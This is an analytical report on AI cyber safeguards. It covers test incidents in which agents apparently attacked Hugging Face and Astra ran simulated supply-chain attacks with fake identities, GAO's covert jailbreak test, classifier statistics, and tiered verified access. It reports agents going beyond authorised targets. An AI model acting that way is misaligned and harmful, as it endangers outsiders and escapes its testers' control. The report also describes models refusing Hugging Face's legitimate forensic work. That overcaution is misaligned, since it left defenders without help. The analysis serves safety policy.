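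An hour or so is short compared with the almost 13 hours the agents took to get from one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters. But OpenAI may not be able to keep to it, because when it published the plan in August it was still building the tools to halt tests across the whole organisation and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. The need for these tools was clear in July, when OpenAI found a version of the research model still running after reporting that all work with the model's family had been shut down by July 23. It stopped that version on July 29.

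Outside testers will need the same powers, since two of the three cases involved one. OpenAI said in August that its review of third-party testing would cover isolation, passwords and keys, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly testers must report an incident. An agreement on these points would also make clear who must check the internet connection, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked.

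### Testing against simulated outsiders

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on September 28, shows how a tester can study the same behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, as the Mythos 5 agent tried to do in July. AISI simulated the outsiders in its evaluation and found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

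On the live internet, attacks like these could have had real victims. In simulation, AISI could compare the models without putting anybody at risk.

By contrast, OpenAI said at Astra's launch that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by Socket, a software security company. Socket criticised the launch announcement for leaving out the outside findings, although OpenAI did describe them in the system card. Those findings included simulated attacks on open-source maintainers, in which Astra created fake identities.

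Both results could be correct. OpenAI designed its test around decoys like the targets in its own incident, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misbehaviour without learning to respect limits in general. On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how the decoy test related to Astra's training. Ability may also partly explain AISI's result, as it may in the July test. A tester can separate ability from inclination by counting failed attempts as well as completed attacks.

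Simulation has the same weakness as decoys, since a model that recognises a fake maintainer may behave differently with a real one. It might attack more often because it believes nobody will be hurt, or less often because it suspects that its conduct is being tested. AISI's results are therefore better suited to comparing models under the same conditions than to predicting how often Astra would attack real people. Even that comparison is fair only if the models are about equally likely to recognise the simulation.

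### The lack of a shared standard

The organisations that had the incidents first promised these practices separately. In August, OpenAI said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other developers to work on common practices. It also said it expected to contribute to a white paper that Irregular was preparing on containment and running cyber tests safely.

AISI followed with two posts in October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, on October 1, covered the security changes AISI had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, on October 12, more than two months after the incidents, set out the practices AISI considered most urgent and how it would work with industry to develop them.

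A shared standard would be particularly useful when a developer supplies the model and another organisation supplies the test environment. It would also need a way to check that testers comply. OpenAI's claims about its harness, action review and monitoring all come from its own analysis of its own incident, and outside testers have no independent figures to help them decide which safeguards to leave on.

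## The case for strict refusals by default at public release

Under a strict default, a model refuses dangerous requests from anyone the developer hasn't vetted. The basic reason for this at public release is that the developer mostly doesn't know who its users are and can't control what they do with an answer. A tester, by contrast, knows who is using the model and can disconnect the machine from the internet.

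Suppose somebody asks a model how to get past the login page of a hospital's patient database. The person may work for the hospital's security team or may be planning to extort money from the hospital. Both could type the same words, and an extortionist can easily claim to be a security tester. Unless something else in the conversation reveals the person's intent, the developer has to choose one response for everybody who might send that request.

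Whether a model should refuse a request depends on how much harm the answer could do, as well as on how many of the people asking are malicious. A legitimate user who is refused usually loses some time, while a successful attack with a pathogen could kill a great many people. Refusing can therefore be right even if nearly everyone asking is honest. The argument is much weaker where the worst outcome is modest, or where refusing does harm by stopping a defender from fixing a flaw that attackers already know about.

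Most people probably use a chatbot with its default settings, so a strict default would apply to nearly all of them. Those who never need attack code would lose little. But a strict default only works if loosening it requires something attackers find hard to supply, such as a verified identity. If anyone could turn off refusals with a click, attackers would do so too.

It is also easier to correct a model that refuses too much than one that refuses too little. A developer can loosen an overly strict model within a week, having annoyed some customers. Tightening an overly permissive model doesn't take back the instructions it has already given out, and if the developer published the weights, it can't tighten the copies people have downloaded.

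OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

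The period of restricted access can be short. In November 2026, OpenAI put its GPT-6.2 models on general sale two weeks after restricting comparable cyber abilities to vetted security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. But the models' system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, limits reduced cyber refusals at launch to a small group that OpenAI approves separately. The default safeguards are therefore a large part of what keeps ordinary customers from using the models' full attack abilities.

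Competition may push developers to loosen default refusals too soon. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, says developers' incentives mainly favour improving performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use.

### How developers make a default strict

A developer first has to write down what the model should refuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a fairly narrow rule, under which Grok refuses requests "with a clear intent to violate the law" but answers sensitive or controversial questions. xAI trains the model on example responses that begin with reasoning about this policy. It then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The harmless ones matter because a model trained only on harmful requests could score perfectly by refusing everything.

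For the most dangerous subjects, xAI adds an input filter that blocks requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. It describes no similar filter for cyberattacks. It thought Grok 4.20 added little risk there because the model did no better than its rivals on a hacking benchmark. So the same product can have a stricter default for weapons than for hacking.

xAI's results also vary with the kind of work. On several thousand prohibited chat requests, Grok's rate of compliance rounded to zero, and it reached only 1–2% when xAI added users' jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks a model to carry out malicious tasks with tools, Grok complied 30% of the time without any jailbreak. Part of the gap may come from the tests themselves, since xAI wrote the chat test and others wrote AgentHarm. But the result suggests that a default can look very strict in conversation and still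 let an agent commit fraud.

Whoever writes the system prompt can weaken the default further. In a separate xAI audit, the new Grok model's violation rate in agentic tasks rose from 18% to 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. The older Grok 4's rate was 16% with or without such a prompt. xAI attributes the increase to the new model following system prompts more closely, which business customers presumably wanted.

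OpenAI can change its written policy without retraining a classifier, because its Safety Reasoner, the slower of the two models that check requests, reads the policy each time it makes a judgement. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that it adjusts its policies as it learns more about the risks in actual use. The Safety Reasoner has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI also concedes in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from a policy.

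A model with strict defaults can still give a partial answer instead of refusing outright. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, it could explain what the poison does to the body and how hospitals treat it, but leave out the chemistry. Yuan Yuan and colleagues call such answers "safe completions" in a 2025 paper, and xAI uses training methods similar to theirs. OpenAI also uses the term in Astra's system card, which reports separate tests of safe completions for users under 18 and for agentic tasks.

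Partial answers make a strict policy less of a burden on honest users, who still learn something, but they also make the boundary harder to check. A grader can easily recognise a refusal, but has to know the subject well to tell whether a partial answer reveals too much. An attacker may also be able to combine several partial answers that each look harmless.

Developers also have to repeat this work for each model. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the system card passages that thezvi quotes.

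### What a blocking classifier gets wrong

Malicious requests are probably a small share of what a popular model receives, so even an accurate classifier will block many legitimate requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a model's 1,000,000 requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, more than ten legitimate requests for every malicious one.

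The picture changes a great deal if 1% of the requests are malicious instead of 0.1%:

| Out of 1,000,000 requests (invented) | 0.1% malicious | 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 950 | 9,500 |
| Malicious requests let through | 50 | 500 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one stopped | 10.5 | 1.04 |
| Share of blocked requests that were malicious | 8.7% | 49.0% |

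The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, so a developer can improve the ratio without a more accurate classifier by using a strict one only where malicious requests are more common. This is a good reason for OpenAI to refuse more requests from accounts it rates as higher-risk.

At 10.5 to 1, the classifier does more good than harm if stopping a malicious request prevents, on average, more than 10.5 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one causes. That is very plausible for help with a pathogen, but much less plausible for a question about scanning a network. This calculation counts every stopped request as harm prevented, although the sender can try again.

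Checking requests in two stages can reduce false alarms. Suppose a first classifier that uses little compute flags 99% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. A second classifier that uses more compute checks only the flagged requests, and blocks 96% of the malicious ones and 1% of the legitimate ones. If 1,000 requests in a million are malicious, the pair blocks about 950 of them and about 500 legitimate requests. A single classifier that blocked 1% of all legitimate requests would block 9,990. The second classifier has to check only about 5% of the traffic. This works only if the second classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

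The best published figures are close to this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system for Anthropic's Claude models, tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. In this shadow deployment, the system classified requests but didn't block any. It would have refused 0.05% of them, or 500 in a million, and it increased the computation required by 3.5%. In attack tests, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

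The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false alarm rate may be lower still. But it reveals little about how many malicious requests the system missed. If 1,000 in every million requests were malicious, a system that refused only 500 would have missed at least half of them. It could have caught 95% only if malicious requests made up no more than about 0.053% of the traffic. Requests for help with the gravest harms may well be that rare, but that can't be determined from the refusal rate.

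OpenAI's hard test of the GPT-5.6 Sol classifiers measured the opposite error, missed malicious requests. The catch rate in biology was close to the one in the invented example. In cybersecurity it was 80.6%, which would let through 194 of the 1,000 malicious requests. OpenAI's catch rates shouldn't be combined with Claude's refusal rate, because the two come from different systems and different requests.

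Developers also publish F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On two public sets of moderation examples, the models OpenAI compared in October 2025 scored from about 76% to 83%. These scores concern general moderation and depend heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. The single classifier in the table would score about 16% when 0.1% of requests are malicious and about 65% when 1% are. A reader therefore can't use an F1 score to predict how many honest customers a classifier will block.

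### The US government's covert test

All this effort might seem pointless if people can talk a chatbot out of refusing. GAO investigators tried this in spring 2026 without telling the developers. They chose the four most used chatbots, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid.

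GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards on all four chatbots. The safeguards did come into play on each one, through refusals, removed information or account suspensions. Even so, each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help somebody carry out an attack. GAO published the report on November 18 without the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

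GAO called the plans largely viable after checking them with experts and visiting sites. The plans contained errors, including a date with no event scheduled and some inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The test is therefore strong evidence that capable, patient people could get past these safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped them.

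Anthropic similarly replied that GAO couldn't measure "uplift", the help a user gets beyond what they could have found or worked out anyway, because it hadn't compared the chatbots with anything else. Anthropic also objected to comparing the chatbots with one another, since they had different scenarios. GAO agreed that there were too few trials to compare the chatbots or to reach statistical significance. It accepted that a controlled comparison with ordinary web search would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

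Researchers could measure how much a chatbot adds to a search engine by giving two similar groups the same planning task, one with only a search engine and the other with a chatbot as well. Experts who didn't know which tools each person had used would mark the plans. A third group with a reduced-refusal version of the chatbot would show how much the safeguards had held back the second group.

Anthropic's objection also bears on how much good refusing would have done. If a search engine would have produced equally good plans in the same time, the chatbots did little harm by helping, and refusing would have prevented little. The case for a strict default is strongest where a model offers something a search engine doesn't, such as patient correction of a beginner's mistakes.

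OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators supplied. The company also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and sent the same prompts to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI thought three of the original responses fell short of its policies and said Astra refused the prompts that led to them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

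This is some evidence of improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI verified it. Replaying old requests is also an easier test than the original. GAO's investigators could change their approach when ChatGPT refused, while a replay only tests how Astra responds to wording developed for a different model. A fairer test would give new investigators another 12 hours with Astra.

OpenAI counted three poor responses out of 325, or about 0.9%. A developer may see that as a low failure rate, but a similar rate can still give a persistent attacker a high chance of success. If each of 325 requests had an independent 1% chance of getting a forbidden answer, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%.

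The other companies also said their products had improved since the spring. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, said GAO had used paid accounts in the United States, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. It is reasonable to be more suspicious of free and foreign accounts, but an attacker can presumably buy an American subscription too. FedScoop reports that Kevin Walsh, who worked on the GAO report, said in the agency's video interview about it that current technology cannot determine the motive behind a question.

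The claims of improvement are plausible but hard to check, because GAO's report appeared about half a year after its tests, and by then any developer could say that the tested model was out of date. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reason to withhold the prompts from the public, but the companies need them to fix the weaknesses.

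### What a safeguard is worth when people can get past it

A safeguard that only delays an attacker can still be useful if the developer notices the attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system blocks 95% of malicious requests and the developer closes an account after ten blocks. An attacker who needs one forbidden answer has about a 40% chance of getting it before losing the account, while an attacker who needs five has about a 1 in 2,300 chance. If the developer never closed accounts, the second attacker would get all five after about 100 requests on average.

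These odds assume that each request succeeds or fails independently, so they overstate the safeguard's protection. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for all five answers, and one who loses an account can open another. Still, the example shows why an attack that needs many answers is easier to stop than one that needs a single answer.

A developer with an inaccurate classifier also can't ban users for repeated blocks without losing many of its best customers. If ten blocks lead to a ban and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, an honest user will lose the account after about 1,000 requests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, that would take about 20,000 requests.

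GAO's results suggest that the companies got plenty of warning but reacted slowly. One company told GAO that its model had refused about a third of more than 300 prompts and redirected another third towards something less harmful. A limit of ten refusals would have ended that test early. The only account suspension that IBTimes UK mentions came after testing had finished. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether they were protecting the public or had made a mistake.

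OpenAI told ABC News that it uses monitoring, human review and enforcement to deal with misuse, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Those measures may work better against ordinary criminals than against government investigators, who were not planning a real attack and left fewer signs of one. But the covert test gives no reason to assume that the measures work quickly.

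A late reaction can still help. Someone planning a bombing has to buy materials and visit the site, so if the company warns the police the next day, they could have weeks to act. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the GAO report, wants developers to report illegal activity to law enforcement. A cyberattack may leave far less time, because an agent can use an exploit as soon as it has written it.

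## The case for fewer default refusals and wider verified access

A strict default can also cut off defenders' help in the middle of an attack, when they are short of time. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, after it detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff wanted AI models to read the attack log, reconstruct what the attacker had done, and list the credentials it had touched. They first tried "frontier models behind commercial APIs", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face says those safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

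The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face adds that open-weight models deciphered most of the code the agents had encrypted (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

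The disclosure didn't name the models that had refused. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face's longer report of July 27 identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", so they apparently did some of it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called it infuriating that the victim couldn't use OpenAI's models against an attack by OpenAI's models, but he was guessing that those models had refused too.

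Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. The loss was probably modest, because a company that hosts open models has the staff and hardware to run one. A hospital or a town council might have had nothing to switch to. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident, but wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

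### How often the defaults get in the way

Anthropic has published one figure for how often its safeguards affect ordinary users. Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, has classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older model for the time being.

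An average over all sessions can hide a high rate among a small group of users. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions involve security work and all 40 fall back to the older model, the overall rate is 4%, but every security specialist is affected. The figure also includes both correct and mistaken interventions, so the rate of over-refusal could be anywhere below it. It isn't comparable with the 0.05% from the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which counted single requests and covered different subjects.

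In October, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. With the default safeguards on, the classifiers blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). This result measures strictness but not over-refusal, since a developer that wants a strict default would want those runs blocked. Testing for over-refusal requires legitimate tasks that resemble attacks, such as those involving Hugging Face's logs.

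Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Willison says Fable 5 refused to proofread his article about the attack and switched him to a weaker model. LeMagIT's French report *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* describes malware analysts who were impressed by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. One of them said it made his team wonder why they paid Anthropic. Another gave K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same task. Claude was faster, but K3 found a technical marker that Claude missed. A single task can't show whether safeguards affected the result.

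Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", and says it is trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code.

### Narrowing the default for everyone

One remedy is for models to refuse fewer requests, regardless of who makes them. xAI's policy for Grok comes close to this by reserving refusals for requests that show a clear intent to break the law. Submitting a log of someone else's attack doesn't show that intent, so a model that followed the policy should have helped Hugging Face.

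But an attacker can leave out any malicious intent or lie about it. In recent breaches, attackers persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. xAI's own results are also a warning, because Grok complied with malicious requests far more often as an agent than in chat. Those results don't show how many honest users benefited from the looser rule, so they are better evidence of its possible harms than of its benefits.

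Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, goes further than xAI. After the attack he wrote that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Hugging Face would gain from this because its business is hosting such models. His position is also bolder than the company's own disclosure.

Still, the argument has force. A developer can't list everyone who may need to defend a computer, and many of them won't know they need help until an attack has started. Łukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Open weights would also let defenders keep sensitive evidence on their own machines.

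Defensive and offensive work overlap so much that a strict rule is bound to block both. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a dispute over a paper in which researchers asked Fable 5 to "fix this code" on software with known flaws. With several manual steps, a person could turn the model's answers into scripts that tested whether an exploit worked. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that this was the cycle of finding, fixing and testing that defenders need AI to perform, not a jailbreak. She compared the reaction with the overly broad export controls on "intrusion software" that countries agreed to in 2013 under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

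A developer could narrow default refusals by type of work instead of by stated intent. Explaining the commands in an old attack log tells the person who wrote them little new, whereas writing a new exploit may help an attacker a great deal. Allowing such explanations would cover much of what Hugging Face needed. The boundary wouldn't be clean, because an attacker could submit a broken exploit as "evidence" and ask why it had failed.

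### Loosening the default for checked users

The other remedy keeps default refusals strict for the public and gives verified users wider access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, argued for this after the July attack, telling CNA that developers should move from one refusal layer for everybody to "controlled capability allocation".

OpenAI already had such a scheme. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with classifiers that block less, so that they can analyse malware, take compiled programs apart and check that a patch works. The safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, began as a limited preview for defenders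 of critical infrastructure and allows authorised penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

OpenAI illustrates its access levels with a published flaw in web software. The default model declines to write a working exploit and offers a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but declines to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to do that too, although the sample request contains only an address and no evidence that the user has permission to attack it. At the most permissive level, preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the checks OpenAI made before the conversation began.

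OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic instead released Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that secure critical software, got access first. Anthropic charged the same price for both models. It also planned a biology version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

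Selling one model at two levels of access lets the developer change a customer's access without further training, and open one subject while keeping another closed. The developer also has no second, more permissive set of weights to guard. But removing classifiers does not change the refusals that the model learned in training, which may be why OpenAI trained a separate version for its most specialised users.

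OpenAI has since reorganised its scheme under the name Daybreak. According to Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*, Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for riskier research. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the new model can find unknown flaws and chain exploits together.

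On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers above the public default. The table shows the CyScenarioBench results alongside the conditions that Help Net Security reports. The figure for a model with no safeguards comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

| Access | Who can get it | Work allowed | Attack runs completed |
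|---|---|---|---|
| Public default | Anyone | Code review, fixing known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code, sorting alerts | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams protecting their own systems, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Adds incident investigation, malware analysis and checking whether flaws are real | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Internal and government testing teams, security testing firms | Adds authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | 34 of 50 |
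| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Adds tests of systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfers | 67.6% with no safeguards |

The Red Team result, 68%, is effectively what the model achieves without safeguards. The classifiers didn't interrupt any of those runs, although they still block actions such as deploying ransomware. Under Defense Access they interrupted 46 runs, and the other four all succeeded. A verified defender could therefore sometimes complete an attack that the tier isn't meant to allow.

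These results show that the tiers separate one kind of attack work from another, but not whether Defense Access is useful for defence. To show that, Anthropic would need to report how often the classifiers interrupt malware analysis or forensic investigations at that tier. That figure would matter more to a customer in Hugging Face's position than any in the table.

### Approval, favouritism and stolen accounts

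The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days. It says reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks, though organisations that qualify get Defense Access while they wait. A victim that applied on the first day of an attack of that length might not get access until the attack was ending. OpenAI had an unusual incentive to act quickly, and it had brought Hugging Face into its programme by July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

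Verified access therefore works best for people who apply before they need it. An emergency route might help those who haven't. A developer could give a company temporary access for log analysis alone, after confirming by telephone that the request came from its security staff. Attackers would try to abuse this route, so it should allow very little beyond analysis.

Delays in opening a programme can matter more than delays in approving an application. In June, Anthropic was working on wider access to Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The wider programme opened four months later, and in the meantime a capable security firm outside Glasswing could have met every reasonable condition and still not had the model.

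The charge of favouring large firms is partly fair. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and several big accountancy firms among its Daybreak partners. The partners use the models on behalf of their customers, who don't get direct access. A small organisation can benefit, but presumably only by hiring a partner or buying its products.

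Both companies have also tried to reach smaller defenders. Individuals can verify their identity with OpenAI to get fewer refusals, according to *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* by jakubfras, a blogger who went through the process. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to a Daybreak initiative that prioritizes water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Anthropic admits individual researchers to Defense Access but not to Red Team Access, and it looks for a record of reported vulnerabilities. A talented beginner doesn't have one, and may find it harder to build one without the tools established researchers use.

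Verified access also has to be protected against theft. OpenAI requires phishing-resistant login protection from individuals who use its most permissive models, and organisations can instead attest that their own sign-on system has it. This is a sensible precaution against stolen passwords, but it may do less against a dishonest employee or malware on the computer of someone who has already logged in. Keys that let software use a model are another weak point if their owner leaves them exposed. The July agents used credentials exposed in this way, and an attacker who found a verified customer's key might get that customer's looser limits.

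For this reason, developers keep monitoring users after approving them. OpenAI says the controls on Daybreak partners can include defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it retain data to check for misuse. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it introduced a 30-day retention period that also applied to business customers.

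Retention creates a problem for the people the programme is meant to help. Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because no credentials left its systems, and a company under attack may be unwilling to send credentials to a developer that stores them. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations it has already approved to use its newest top models without retention. It also planned to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. That might remove much of the objection, although small organisations may lack the staff to manage it.

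### What a default can withhold when open models are close behind

Strict default refusals keep help from attackers only if they can't get it elsewhere. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says many users find GLM-5.2 as good, or nearly as good, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. He expects that an attacker could trivially remove its refusals and run it privately on eight high-end chips. If he is right, a hosted model that refuses to write an ordinary attack script mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

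Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 on Hugging Face whose publishers had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. People or programs downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days, according to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*. These figures are weak evidence of danger, though, because many of the models may be small or weak, one user can download a model repeatedly, and most downloaders may have no interest in hacking.

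A few months can also make a large difference in capability. Willison recounts that in the original study of ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July attack, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 solved 54. The other combinations of model and agent software solved fewer than 15 each. An open model that matches the frontier models of a few months ago in everyday coding could still be far behind the current ones at writing exploits. By withholding the newest abilities, a developer may give defenders a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

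The argument from open models is therefore strong for routine security tasks and much weaker for abilities that only the best models have. Hugging Face could defend itself because GLM-5.2, an open model, was available to defenders too. The attack came from a developer's own test, not from a criminal with an open model or a jailbroken product, so the commercial models' refusals hindered the defender without slowing the attack.

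Delay is useful only if defenders use the time well. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Of these, more than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because its survey reached only some partners. But ETV Bharat notes that the data came from 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways.

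The number is impressive, but it can't show how much the looser safeguards contributed, because the partners also had a more capable model than the public did for part of that time, and perhaps more staff working on the problem. OpenAI's announcement also says that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization", since the flaw still has to be fixed.

### The missing measurements

Approval times are the easiest data for a developer to publish. The median and the slowest tenth would be more useful than an average, which could hide long waits for everyone else behind a few quick decisions for famous companies. It would also help to break these figures down by size of organisation and country, and to publish the share of applicants refused and the share of those who won on appeal.

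Misuse rates are harder to interpret. A developer could report the number of confirmed cases per 1,000 accounts at each tier, along with their severity, but it will probably detect more misuse at tiers it monitors closely. Small programmes also provide little evidence. If a tier had 1,000 independent accounts and no misuse in a year, the true annual rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, and even one case might be too many for tests on a power grid.

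When a programme has a waiting list, a developer could use it to test whether access helps. It could admit a random half of several hundred eligible organisations at once and the rest three months later. Both groups would keep their usual tools, including open-weight models, because defenders without access would use those. The developer should compare how many serious flaws each group fixed and how long each fix took. It would admit organisations facing a live attack immediately and exclude them from the results.

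Developers could measure over-refusal with real evidence from finished incidents. Hugging Face has reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and outside testers could turn these into forensic tasks once Hugging Face had removed the credentials. They would run the tasks at every access level and on an open-weight model, then add requests to use the same material to prepare a new attack. If a model at its default access level refused both sets equally often, it would be failing to distinguish forensic work from attack preparation, which was Hugging Face's complaint. If it refused only the attack requests, most defenders wouldn't need special access for this kind of work.

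## How test results decide the safeguards a model ships with

Developers who measure misuse and over-refusal must still decide how dangerous a model must be before its public default becomes strict. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a policy for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping somebody with basic technical training create a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel weapon.

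Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 in February 2026. It organised the new version around Risk Reports on its models and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work. The policy also separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones.

The table sets out the steps from test to release under OpenAI's framework.

| Step | What OpenAI's framework requires | What OpenAI has to judge |
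|---|---|---|
| Measure ability | Test a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Compare with a threshold | Check scores against preset marks, then weigh all the evidence | Where the marks belong, and what counts as crossing |
| Choose safeguards | List the ways severe harm could happen and match safeguards to each | Which of those ways are plausible |
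| Test the safeguards | Measure how well each one works against a target | How high the target should be |
| Judge the remaining risk | An internal advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | How much risk is acceptable |
| Decide who gets access | Limit dangerous abilities to trusted users where that is part of the protection | Whom to trust |
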